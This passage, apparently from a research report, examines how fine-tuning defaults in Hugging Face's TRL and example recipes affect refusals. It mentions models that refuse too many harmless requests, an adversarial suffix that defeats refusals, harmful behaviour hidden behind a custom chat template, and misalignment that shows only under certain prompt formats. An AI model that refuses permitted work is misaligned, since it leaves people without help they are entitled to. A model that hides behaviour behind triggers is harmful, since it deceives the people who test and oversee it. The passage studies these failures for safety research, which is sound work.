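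DeepSeek's experience gives some reason for caution. By Hugging Face's account, after training R1 on mathematics, code and logic, the company collected 600,000 reasoning samples from the resulting model, added 200,000 samples of other kinds, and ran supervised fine-tuning again. It then ran a final stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Evidently DeepSeek didn't expect training on checkable tasks to make a model behave acceptably on everything else. But DeepSeek started from a base model, so this is evidence that such training doesn't add safety, and only weak evidence about whether it removes any.

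The exchange over ingambe's code change doesn't settle the question either. Gallouédec named safety as one purpose of the penalty, but neither he nor ingambe measured refusals, and ingambe's longest experiment was short and used a very small model. The strongest argument against the new default is that any harm it caused would be hard to notice, because the reward would rise as expected and the log would no longer include the divergence.

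An experiment on one chat model could separate the effect of beta, the weight on the drift penalty, from that of the data. Each run would train the model on the same problems, with beta set to 0, 0.001 or 0.04, and stop at the same accuracy. The experiment would then compare the share of harmful test requests that each trained model answers. If the runs instead stopped after the same number of updates, the one at 0.04 might look safer only because the penalty had slowed its learning.

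## Chat templates, system prompts and which words are trained on

Before computing the loss, a trainer turns each conversation into a single string of text, selects which parts to train on, and cuts the string off if it is too long. Some of these steps mainly affect the quality of a model's answers, but researchers have measured large changes in how often a model answers harmful requests when the chat template or the system prompt changes.

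### One conversation in two formats

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, and only the markers in that sequence separate the user's words from the assistant's. Suppose that a user writes "Hello, how are you?", the assistant replies with an offer of help, and the user says they want to show off chat templating. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a manual page, gives the exact text that this becomes for Mistral 7B Instruct. Another copy of the guide, *chat templating*, gives the text for *Zephyr*. The words are the same in both, but the templates put different things around them:

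| Position | Mistral 7B Instruct | *Zephyr* |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | A start-of-sequence marker | Nothing |
| Before each user message | A marker that opens an instruction, then a space | A marker that names the user, then a line break |
| After each user message | A space, then a marker that closes the instruction | An end-of-sequence marker, then a line break |
| Before the assistant's reply | Nothing | A marker that names the assistant, then a line break |
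| After the assistant's reply | An end-of-sequence marker | An end-of-sequence marker, then a line break |

Both models share a base model, so the difference comes entirely from their later training. When someone uses Zephyr, the software also has to add the assistant's marker after the last user message. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) calls a wrong format a "silent error" because the software reports no problem and the model gives much worse answers. Raschka's *why prompt templates matter* describes a smaller mistake that can also be silent, in which a program adds a second start marker to text that already has one. Both warnings are about quality, and neither author tested refusals.

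Until 2023, Hugging Face's Transformers library stored chat formats in its own code and used, for example, one format for every Llama model. Hugging Face then moved the format into a template, a short program saved with each model. The publisher of a community model can now change its format without changing the library, and people who download the model get the new format by default.

### Why refusals depend on the format

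A developer's safety training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests in a particular format, but the effect may not fully carry over to the same requests in another format.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared three prompt formats on the same Llama 2 7B Chat weights, before any further training. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to 400 direct harmful requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only answers that scored 5 counted as harmful. The harmful-response rate was 2.75% with Meta's chat markers, 11.75% with a minimal plain-text format, and 16.25% with the plain-text layout of Alpaca, an early instruction dataset.

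The markers made almost no difference to Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, however. Its harmful-response rate was about 50% both with its own markers and with the Alpaca layout. The model probably had little safety training for a change of format to weaken.

More recently, *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reported examples in which STAR-1, a safety-trained reasoning model, rejected malicious prompts in the usual format but complied without the formatting. The examples support the explanation, but they are case studies from a paper that proposes a remedy, so they don't establish how common the failure is.

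TRL's default is a sensible one from this point of view. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for supervised fine-tuning, the trainer applies the chat template to conversations, as in DPO. For a chat model, this is normally the template its developer supplied. The format can still change in several ways:

- If the dataset contains plain text, the trainer uses it as it is, so a chat model may train on text without any of its usual markers.
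- A user can name another model's template. One of Hugging Face's examples trains a Qwen base model with the template of SmolLM3, a different model.
- Some options require features that most templates lack. For model families it knows, TRL then swaps in a modified template without the user having to ask.

The modified templates are meant only to mark for the trainer where the assistant's words begin and end, and to keep the text of earlier messages unchanged as a conversation grows. The first two routes are riskier for refusals, but both depend on the user's choices. Axolotl, Unsloth and LLaMA-Factory also let users pick a template by name, which can replace the one saved with the model. Users can check the result by printing a processed example before training.

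### System prompts that the user never wrote

A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, usually about how the assistant should behave. If the user doesn't supply one, the template may insert its own. In an example from Hugging Face, the template turns a conversation containing only "Hi!" into text that opens with the system message "You are a helpful assistant."

The model's developer usually writes the default system prompt, since it is part of the template. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) gives the default prompt for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which names the model and its maker and describes the model as a helpful assistant. Such prompts help a model answer questions like "Who are you?". Qwen3 has no default system prompt but can still identify its maker.

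Some defaults are meant to affect behaviour more broadly. Lyu and colleagues describe two chat models from the company MosaicML. If the user didn't supply another prompt, the models' software inserted a sentence about an assistant that gives "helpful and honest answers". Mistral also wrote a safety prompt, but users had to turn it on.

Llama 2's safety prompt, which was about 80 words, told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, and to explain when a question made no sense. Meta used it in all the safety evaluations in its technical report and then made it the default in its official code. In August 2023 Meta removed it as the default because users had found that the model refused too many harmless requests. Meta kept the prompt available as an example.

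Lyu and colleagues found that adding the prompt to the original model lowered the harmful-response rate from 2.75% to zero, but also lowered the share of school mathematics problems that the model answered correctly from 20.3% to 6.5%. Even without the prompt, the model retained some of what it had learned from such prompts, because Meta had generated safe answers with safety prompts in place and then trained the model on those answers without the prompts.

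Meta's change is an unusually clear case of a default acting as policy. Everyone who updated the official code and ran it without choosing a system prompt got a less cautious model, even though Meta had not changed the weights.

### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

The usual advice is to train a model in the same format in which people will use it. Lyu and colleagues tested whether this is also the safest choice. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat for six passes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that has nothing to do with harmful requests. They repeated each run with three random seeds, then tested the finished models in several formats:

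| Format in training | Format in use | Correct answers in mathematics | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Chat markers | 20.3% | 2.75% |
| No further training | Chat markers and safety prompt | 6.5% | 0% |
| Chat markers | Chat markers | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | Chat markers and safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | Chat markers | 31.6% | 6.8% |
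| Chat markers | Chat markers and safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca layout, no markers | Alpaca layout, no markers | 34.0% | 57.5% |
| Alpaca layout, no markers | Chat markers and safety prompt | 24.0% | 0.1% |

When each model was used in the format it was trained in, the model trained with the safety prompt was less safe than the one trained without it. A plausible reason is that every training example paired the safety prompt with a direct answer, so the prompt became a cue for answering, whereas a prompt absent from training keeps more of its original association with caution. Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the mechanism is limited.

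They therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it when people use the model. In the runs with chat markers, this lowered accuracy in mathematics by 3.5 percentage points and reduced the harmful-response rate from 18.1% to 1.1%. Stopping training early gave a worse balance between accuracy and safety. Training with one safety prompt and using the model with another didn't work well either.

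Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and datasets. ChatDoctor consists of medical conversations, and OpenOrca contains answers to a wide range of instructions. These are harmful-response rates on the same 400 requests, with chat markers throughout:

| Model and training data | Original model with safety prompt | Prompt in neither training nor use | Prompt in both | Prompt in use only |
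|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 0% | 11.0% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2, ChatDoctor | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 0.8% | 36.3% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.8% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 4.5% | 77.3% | 48.0% | 19.0% |

Adding the prompt only in use gave the lowest rate of any trained model in every row. The Mistral result is less reassuring, since its 19% rate is still more than four times that of the original model with the same prompt. The strategy also protected less well against a deliberate attack. When Lyu and colleagues added a computer-generated suffix designed to defeat refusals, the mathematics-trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 15% of requests with the safety prompt, compared with 2% for the original model.

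Another common remedy is to mix refusals into the training data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the mathematics data. With the safety prompt in both training and use, the harmful-response rate fell from 15.8% to 2.5% in a single run. But the added requests resembled the test requests. The researchers also had GPT-4 write 100 requests that began like mathematics problems but ended by asking for a social media post encouraging something dangerous, such as drunk driving. The model still gave harmful answers to 12% of these. Using the safety prompt only after training reduced this to 4%.

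TRL doesn't use this strategy by default. If the template contains a safety prompt, the trainer inserts it into every training conversation that lacks a system message, which recreates the setup in the "prompt in both" column. Lyu and colleagues found the same loss of safety with MosaicML's short prompt, so a prompt doesn't have to be as long as Meta's to cause it. It's an open question whether a prompt with no safety instruction, like Qwen2.5's, has a similar effect.

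### Later tests and a caution

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), which studies distilling a teacher model into a student, also found that the format matters. A Llama student's usefulness and harmful-response rate both rose sharply early in training with the chat template, and more slowly without it. This complicates the advice because it appears to conflict with Lyu and colleagues, whose highest harmful-response rates came from training without chat markers. The two results are compatible if the student was tested on harmful requests in the chat format, because training without the template would then have changed its behaviour in that format less.

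A model that rarely gives harmful answers in one prompt format can also give them often in another. The Llama model that Lyu and colleagues trained on mathematics with chat markers gave harmful answers to 1.1% of requests with the safety prompt, but 33.5% in the plain Alpaca layout. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ensure that the safety prompt is always used, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only put it in the template, where anyone can delete it.

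*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a related pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, which can worsen a model's answers to unrelated questions. In GPT-4o, this misbehaviour increased when prompts resembled the training data. Some GPT-4.1 models whose training data presented the flawed code as educational gave worse answers to a question about gender roles when it was formatted as a web application template. Changing the format after training may therefore hide bad behaviour without removing it.

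An attacker could exploit this. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a scenario in which someone trains harmful behaviour into a model under a custom template, and a defender who doesn't know that template has to repair the model using only its native format or a minimal one. Anyone who tests a community model only with the template it came with could miss such behaviour. A more careful test would cover the native template, with and without a system prompt, and plain text.

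### Whether the user's words count

The next three choices are known to affect what the model learns and how well it writes. Some could plausibly affect refusals too, but no one has measured whether any of them do.

In SFT, every token of an example adds to the loss, and it adds more the less probability the model gave it. Loss masking leaves some tokens out of that sum, so the model still receives them as input but isn't trained to produce them. TRL's default depends on the dataset's format. If each example is a list of messages, TRL trains the model on the whole text, including the user's messages and any system prompt. If each example is split into a prompt and a completion, TRL trains the model only on the completion.

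Suppose a dataset contains a 60-token harmful request and a 20-token refusal, not counting the markers. If the example is stored as a list of messages, all 80 tokens count toward the loss, and three quarters of them train the model to write the harmful request. If it is stored as a prompt and a completion, only the refusal counts. Each of the refusal's tokens would then have four times as much weight as in the message format if this were the only example in the batch.

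Learning to write a harmful request in the user's position is different from learning to answer it, and the chat template's markers help the model distinguish the two. The more likely problem is that short refusals have less influence on training when the loss also includes long requests. But training on users' messages can help a model learn the vocabulary of a specialised field.

TRL's assistant_only_loss setting trains a model only on the assistant's words in a list of messages, but it is off by default and requires a chat template that marks those words. In the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a user was training a Qwen3.5 base model on text alone, but TRL treated the model as one that also handles images and rejected the setting. Older versions of TRL required users to supply the exact heading that came before each answer, such as "Answer" in a plain-text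 layout, so that TRL could find where to start training.

People can easily believe that masking is on when it isn't. The reply in another thread, *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, explains that the software automatically ignores padding, the filler that makes examples equally long, but that this doesn't mask the questions. The reply recommends inspecting one real batch before training. This problem is less common with DPO, because its loss doesn't train the model to write the prompt.

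### The marker that ends an answer

A model stops writing when it produces an end-of-sequence token, so it needs training examples in which that token follows a finished answer. If a model has no separate padding token, TRL uses the end-of-sequence token as padding. In that case, if a batch contains one example of 80 tokens and another of 100, the trainer adds 20 padding tokens to the shorter one, which then finishes with 21 identical tokens, of which only the first is a real end marker.

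The result depends on how the software identifies the padding to ignore. If it goes by position, it ignores only the last 20 tokens, and the model still learns to stop. If it ignores every token of that type, it also ignores the real end marker in both examples. A chat model would probably still stop because of its earlier training, but a base model might never learn to. Hugging Face says TRL's trainer ignores padding by position, so the problem mainly affects users who supply their own code for building batches. Using a separate padding token avoids it.

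A mismatch between the template and the model's settings can cause similar trouble. Some Qwen base models have a chat template that ends each message with one marker, while the model's settings name a different one as the end of the text. Hugging Face tells users to set the end token themselves in such cases. Otherwise the model may continue past its answer and write the user's next message. This mostly affects quality, and users are likely to notice it quickly.

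### What the trainer cuts off

TRL's default cut-off after 1,024 tokens applies to SFT as well as DPO. In SFT the prompt counts towards the limit, so an example of 1,500 tokens loses its last 476, including the marker that ends the answer. If the prompt alone exceeds the limit and training uses only the completions, the example has no tokens left to train on.

In DPO, the cut can remove the reason for a preference. Suppose that two answers to a medical question are 1,500 tokens long and identical for the first 1,200. The preferred answer then warns about a dangerous dose, while the rejected one recommends it. After the cut, the two answers are the same text, so the model and the reference model each give them equal probabilities. The log-ratio margin is zero and the loss for the pair is

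−ln σ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

It stays there however long training continues, because the gradient that raises the probability of the preferred answer exactly cancels the one that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. If a tenth of the pairs were like this, they would add about 0.07 to the average loss. They would also cap the logged accuracy at 90%, since Hugging Face counts a pair as correct only if the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. A user could easily mistake this for a sign that some preferences are hard to learn.

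Suppose the preferred answer also opens with a friendly greeting and the rejected one doesn't. The cut still removes the warning and the dangerous advice, but it leaves the greeting. Training then makes the model friendlier because of a label that was about safety, and the loss and accuracy improve as expected. This is worse than the first case, where the pair is only wasted.

Many datasets are unaffected. Both answers in UltraFeedback's crab bisque example, for instance, are well within the limit. The limit is more likely to affect long conversations and reasoning models. A reasoning model writes its working before its answer, so if the working takes up more than 1,024 tokens, the part where the model helps or refuses is left out of training. Users can raise the limit or switch it off, which uses more memory, and they can count the examples that exceed it with a few lines of code.

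## The example datasets and recipes that travel with the code

Hugging Face's TRL has no default dataset, but its documentation nearly supplies one. On the DPO page, the quick start, both adapter examples, and the example beside the list of the trainer's arguments all load UltraFeedback.

### From four answers to one pair

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users, and another 10,000 came from UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. The rest included language exercises and questions that can lead a model to repeat a falsehood.

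For each prompt, the researchers picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 then received the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score.

DPO needs pairs, so the *Zephyr* team reduced each group of four answers to two. They took the highest-scored answer as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. They chose at random instead of always rejecting the lowest-scored answer because they wanted more variety and a harder task. Researchers still use these pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a training set of 61,100 of them.

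### Whose preferences they are

Language models both wrote and judged the answers in UltraFeedback, so Liu and colleagues describe training on it as distillation from more capable models rather than learning from human feedback.

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people. Three students judged 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. Guessing would have given 33%, because ties counted as a third verdict. GPT-4 was a fair substitute for these students, but three students can't represent everyone who will use the resulting models.

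Safety isn't one of the four scored qualities. Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. An answer with working instructions scores 5 on all four, while a refusal scores 5 for truthfulness and honesty, 2 for helpfulness and 1 for instruction-following, an average of 3.25. If the choice is based on averages, the answer with the instructions is preferred. These scores are invented, and GPT-4 might mark the instructions down because of its own safety training, but the scoring scheme doesn't require that.

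Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't intentionally add safety-oriented conversations to UltraFeedback, and that models trained on it could still behave badly under adversarial prompts. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) lists toxicity, stereotyping and privacy among the problems that UltraFeedback doesn't resolve. However, when Cui and colleagues used the data for reinforcement learning, GPT-4 rated the resulting model above GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions about toxicity and ethics.

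*Helpful or Safe?* tested this more directly by re-scoring 500 random pairs with three automated scorers. Two general-purpose scorers favoured the same answer as UltraFeedback 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. The third, trained on safety data, agreed only 45.2% of the time, which is 24 pairs fewer than a coin toss would give. That difference is small, but it would rarely arise by chance. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so there is often little difference in safety for the scorer to measure. The result suggests that the labels are mostly unrelated to what this scorer measures, and it is weak evidence that they favour the answers it rates lower.

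### A small share of named datasets

The two most common conversational datasets in Taraghi and colleagues' census were the *Zephyr* team's UltraFeedback pairs, used to train at least 257 adapters (only about one in 200), and the team's version of UltraChat, used to train at least 124 (about one in 400).

TRL's quick start loads a separate copy of UltraFeedback under a different name. That name isn't among the five most common in the census, and the fifth had 67 adapters, so at most 67 adapters listed the quick start's copy. This suggests that not many people publish adapters made by pasting the example. People may well paste it to learn how the trainer works and then switch to their own data.

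The two datasets have had a clearer influence on research. Taraghi and colleagues chose them for their safety experiments partly because they had been used for Zephyr, and Liu and colleagues also followed Zephyr's setup. Much of what is known about how DPO affects models therefore comes from one set of prompts and one judge.

### What the Zephyr team removed

The Zephyr team first ran SFT on the base model Mistral 7B with UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation and filtered out unwanted answers, which left about 200,000 conversations. They ran SFT on these, then DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs.

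The team's paper gives only this kind of disclaimer as an example of an unwanted answer. The model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta / README.md*, describes the change more broadly. It reports that "removing the in-built alignment of these datasets" improved the model's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful, and warns that the model is therefore likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. "In-built alignment" would normally cover refusals of harmful requests as well as needless disclaimers. Neither document lists the filters' rules, so it isn't clear how many real refusals the filters removed.

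The card also gives no before-and-after score for the removal. Zephyr beta, the version described here, scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.88 for the earlier Zephyr alpha and 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters. The filters may not account for all of the 0.46-point improvement over alpha, since other parts of the recipe may also have changed.

The team wrote that they hadn't considered safety, and that suitable synthetic data for it would be harder to curate. When they asked for a scam text message in one example, the model wrote one both before and after DPO, although after DPO it added a disclaimer about educational purposes. The team thought that adding red-teaming examples, which are prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, would probably make the model safer.

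The alignment handbook is Hugging Face's collection of training recipes. Hugging Face released the code for reproducing Zephyr in November 2023, according to the project's catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms, *alignment-handbook*. According to the handbook's introduction, which the entry reproduces, Hugging Face wanted to fill a gap in public advice on how to train models with preferences, "what data to collect, and what metrics to measure".

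A recipe can therefore pass on a choice of data and a standard of success along with its numerical settings. A copy of Zephyr keeps the model card's warning if the publisher copies the card. The page for one compressed copy, Hugging Face's *zephyr 7b beta 5.0bpw exl2*, has a stricter version that limits the model to educational and research use. But someone who applies the recipe to a different model starts with a new card, which won't include the warning unless they add it.

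### The scoring error

Argilla, a company that makes tools for checking training data, was an early user of the recipe. Its staff sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by score and found preferred answers that had the maximum overall score of 10 but highly negative written critiques. They first found hundreds of these cases, and later about 2,000. They reported the error to UltraFeedback's developers and told the Zephyr team, which, according to Argilla, ran an extra experiment to check the proposed alternative.

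Turning the scores into preference pairs amplifies an error like this. UltraFeedback has about 256,000 answers, so 2,000 bad scores would affect 0.8% of them. But an answer with the maximum score usually becomes the preferred one in its pair. If each bad score belongs to a different prompt, up to 2,000 of the roughly 64,000 pairs, or 3%, have a poor answer as the preferred one. The default DPO loss then treats those labels as correct.

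Without waiting for a correction, Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four separate ratings instead of the overall score, and the preferred answer changed in about half of the cases. The error affected only 3% of pairs, so most of the changes must have come from the choice between two kinds of score, both given by GPT-4 to the same answers. The *Zephyr* paper describes selecting the answer with the highest mean score, but Argilla found that the published pairs used the overall score, so even a careful reader of the paper could have misunderstood which preferences the model had learned.

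Argilla then trained a model called Notus with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data:

| Test | Zephyr beta | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.07% | 63.03% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.74% | 15.16% |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 57.45% | 54.37% |

The difference on AlpacaEval is smaller than the standard error of about one percentage point the Zephyr team reported for its score. Perhaps the top two answers to a prompt are often about equally good, so it matters little which is ranked first. The tests may also be too coarse to detect what changed. Neither team measured refusals, so they would have missed any change in those.

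### The benchmark as a hidden setting

Developers usually try several versions of a recipe and publish the one that scores best on a benchmark. The benchmark therefore influences every setting they varied, even though it doesn't appear in any configuration file.

The Zephyr team relied mainly on two chat benchmarks. MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas, including writing, roleplay, coding and mathematics, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, mostly about helpfulness, and GPT-4 decides whether each answer is better than one from an older OpenAI model.

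Removing a model's cautious answers can raise its MT-Bench score. If a model needlessly declines ten of the 160 questions and gets 1 for each, where a direct answer would get 8, removing that habit raises its average by 10 × 7 / 160, or about 0.44 points. That is nearly the whole difference between Zephyr alpha and beta. If the same change also makes the model comply with harmful requests, its score doesn't fall, because none of the eight areas tests for that. Neither benchmark is designed to measure resistance to jailbreaks, protection of private information or unequal treatment of different groups.

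The choice of benchmark also affected how long the team trained. The model card includes the training log, which makes it possible to compare the end of the first pass through the data with the end of the third:

| Measure on held-out pairs | After about one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Preferred answer has the higher implicit reward | 83% | 78% |
| Change in the preferred answer's log-probability | −5 | −45 |
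| Change in the rejected answer's log-probability | −20 | −83 |

The last two rows are the logged rewards divided by the beta of 0.1. By the third pass, the held-out loss was higher than the 0.69 of an untrained model, while the loss on the training pairs had fallen almost to zero. Someone who selected a model by held-out loss would have stopped during the first pass. But a separate one-pass run scored 7.00 on MT-Bench and the three-pass model scored 7.34, so the team chose three. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell nine times as far after three passes as after one. This isn't necessarily harmful, but beta is supposed to limit this kind of drift, and the team had no reason to avoid it from the benchmark scores.

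GPT-4 also both chose the preferred answers in the training data and judged the trained model. The Zephyr team acknowledged that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it. Argilla learned after training Notus that UltraFeedback's prompts include TruthfulQA's questions, so neither model's score on TruthfulQA is reliable.

### What the libraries promote now

TRL's DPO manual still used UltraFeedback as its example in August 2026. Hugging Face also maintains a page of datasets for use with TRL. The most prominent cover helpfulness, summaries, mathematics, sentiment and images, and none of these is a safety dataset. This is understandable, since example datasets mainly have to be small, familiar and in the right format.

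Older recipes also remain in circulation. The *Community Tutorials* list in Hugging Face's 2026 documentation includes a tutorial on running DPO on Mistral 7B and another on fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to produce Persian product catalogues. Both models date from 2023. Oumi, another training library, includes in its source code a ready-made loader for the Zephyr team's version of UltraChat.

*Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, a recipe Hugging Face added to the handbook in February 2024, does use safety data. It starts from red-teaming prompts that Anthropic collected and generates preferences according to written principles. Users can replace the principles, and one variant imitates the style of xAI's Grok assistant. Users have to seek this recipe out, whereas UltraFeedback is in the first example on the DPO page.

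More recent recipes are larger. Hugging Face published a full account of how it trained *SmolLM3* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model, on public datasets with public frameworks. Following such a recipe takes far more work than copying a quick start, so its users are more likely to know what their data contain.

### Whether the data matter more than the settings

Someone could object that the numerical defaults then seem unimportant, because the data determine the direction in which a model changes and beta only affects how far it goes.

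The objection is well supported when models are judged by benchmark scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares different answer pairs for the same UltraFeedback prompts. The starting model averaged 0.506 across four benchmarks. Training on the original pairs added 0.037, random selection from a new pool of answers added 0.046, and the best alternative added 0.137. About 70% of the best set's advantage over the original came from AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the test that Zephyr's developers used. On a benchmark for reward models, the same set gave a much smaller gain than the original pairs (0.100 compared with 0.295), so which data is better depends on the benchmark.

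Settings can reverse the effect of a dataset. In one of the Zephyr team's comparisons, a model that had gone through SFT on UltraChat scored 6.64 on MT-Bench. One pass of DPO on UltraFeedback raised the score to 7.00, whereas one pass of SFT on the same prompts and top-ranked answers lowered it to 6.19.

The evidence on safety doesn't clearly show that data matters most either. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, dropping the chat markers raised the harmful-response rate by more than switching from the safest of three training datasets to the least safe did.

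Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between matched runs trained on conversational data and on coding data. The starting model and the fine-tuning method had clearer effects. But all of these datasets were harmless, and data that contain refusals or deliberately harmful answers could easily matter more than any setting.

It is still unclear whether the training data affects refusals more than beta and the other numerical defaults do. Testing this would require training on several datasets with several values of each setting, then counting refusals. If the data matters most, maintainers would still have influence through the examples they publish, but the census suggests that few people publish adapters trained on the quick start's copy of UltraFeedback. The numerical defaults can affect more models because they still apply when users switch to their own datasets.

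## Learning rate, epochs and the accidental loss of safety training

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. On average, both models gave more harmful responses afterwards, although the data didn't explicitly encourage harmful behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews this finding and several similar later ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that harmful-response rates also rose when Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were fine-tuned for school mathematics, sentiment labelling or coding.

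*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes safety-trained models that gave no harmful answers on a benchmark of harmful requests until the researchers trained all their weights on just 100 harmless examples. Avoiding the examples that conflicted most with the safety training still left one model with a harmful-response rate of 54.2% after fine-tuning, down from 83.0%. Default settings matter here only if gentler ones would have lowered the rate more than this choice of data did.

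### Why refusals are easy to overwrite

One explanation for the accidental loss of safety training is that refusing depends on a small part of what a model has learned. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights.

Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with something like "Sure" the other 1%. The log-odds of a refusal are then ln 99, or about 4.6. Almost every example in a dataset like Alpaca opens with a direct answer, so training on it makes direct openings more likely. If this effect carries over to the harmful request and reduces the log-odds to zero, the model refuses only half the time. It still has all its knowledge of what is dangerous, but once it has written "Sure" it will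 usually go on to answer the request.

Wang and colleagues looked for this process in the weights. They fine-tuned a model on unsafe answers and recorded how its weights changed, which gave them a "danger direction". They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. Its weights moved steadily in that direction, and its safety score from a separate reward model fell from about 5 to below 1.

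The score dropped only from 5 to 4 in the first phase, when the weights covered most of the distance, and collapsed later, when they were moving more slowly. This fits the idea of a "safety basin", a region around the original weights within which a model keeps refusing. The drift appeared in all three models tested, although Llama 3.1 lost safety more evenly when trained on Alpaca. Wang and colleagues also moved the weights along the danger direction without any fine-tuning, and safety fell, so the direction isn't just a by-product of training.

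If such a basin exists, small differences in settings could have large effects near its edge and almost none elsewhere. Tests of the same setting could then easily give different results for different models and datasets.

### Three broad tests

Taraghi and colleagues provide the best evidence that the numerical settings don't matter much. They trained models with SFT or DPO, at a learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.001, for one or five epochs, and repeated each run three times. They used Llama Guard 2, a moderation model from Meta, to classify the answers to 330 harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The share of safe answers from the 235 conversational models fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points (eight or nine requests), which was not statistically significant. Learning rate and number of epochs had no consistent effect. DPO's results varied less than SFT's but were not clearly safer.

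The 96 models trained on code became significantly less safe than their starting models. The researchers trained them using only SFT at the lower learning rate, so the higher learning rate can't have caused the decline.

Two features of the study may hide an effect of the learning rate. First, the researchers removed 29 of the 264 conversational models before the analysis because these had broken down or could no longer hold a sensible conversation. This happened mainly at high learning rates or with particular combinations of method and data. Removing them was reasonable, since nobody would use them, but it also removed some of the most extreme results. Second, the comparison pools four training methods, and a rate of 0.001 is high for LoRA but may be ordinary for methods that train only an artificial prompt.

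Fraser and colleagues found much larger changes. They removed questions about safety from Alpaca and Dolly, then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14,624 examples from each dataset. They used LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002, repeated each run with five random seeds, and saved the model after each of five epochs. Harmful-response rates on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench rose substantially in every case.

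Fraser and colleagues then had the Llama model answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers. This added 50 checkpoints, for a total of 150, and harmful-response rates rose far less. They conclude that the unfamiliar content of the data, rather than the mechanics of training, causes most of the increase in harmful responses.

However, Fraser and colleagues' results are hard to apply to chat models. They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the base versions. If they used the base versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and the rise may mostly show that the models had learned to answer requests of any kind. Training the models on their own unpolished answers would do much less to teach them this.

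The third test is the closest to what a hobbyist does. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used TRL to train four chat models on five harmless datasets. They tried four LoRA settings for each pairing of model and dataset and trained for five epochs. Most of their other settings, including a learning rate of 0.0002, came from Unsloth's documentation. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests from four sources, with Llama Guard 3 as the main judge.

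Harmful-response rates generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. The table gives the rates for the checkpoints that did best on each task, since those are the ones a user would probably keep:

| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
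|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k (science questions with reasoning) | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
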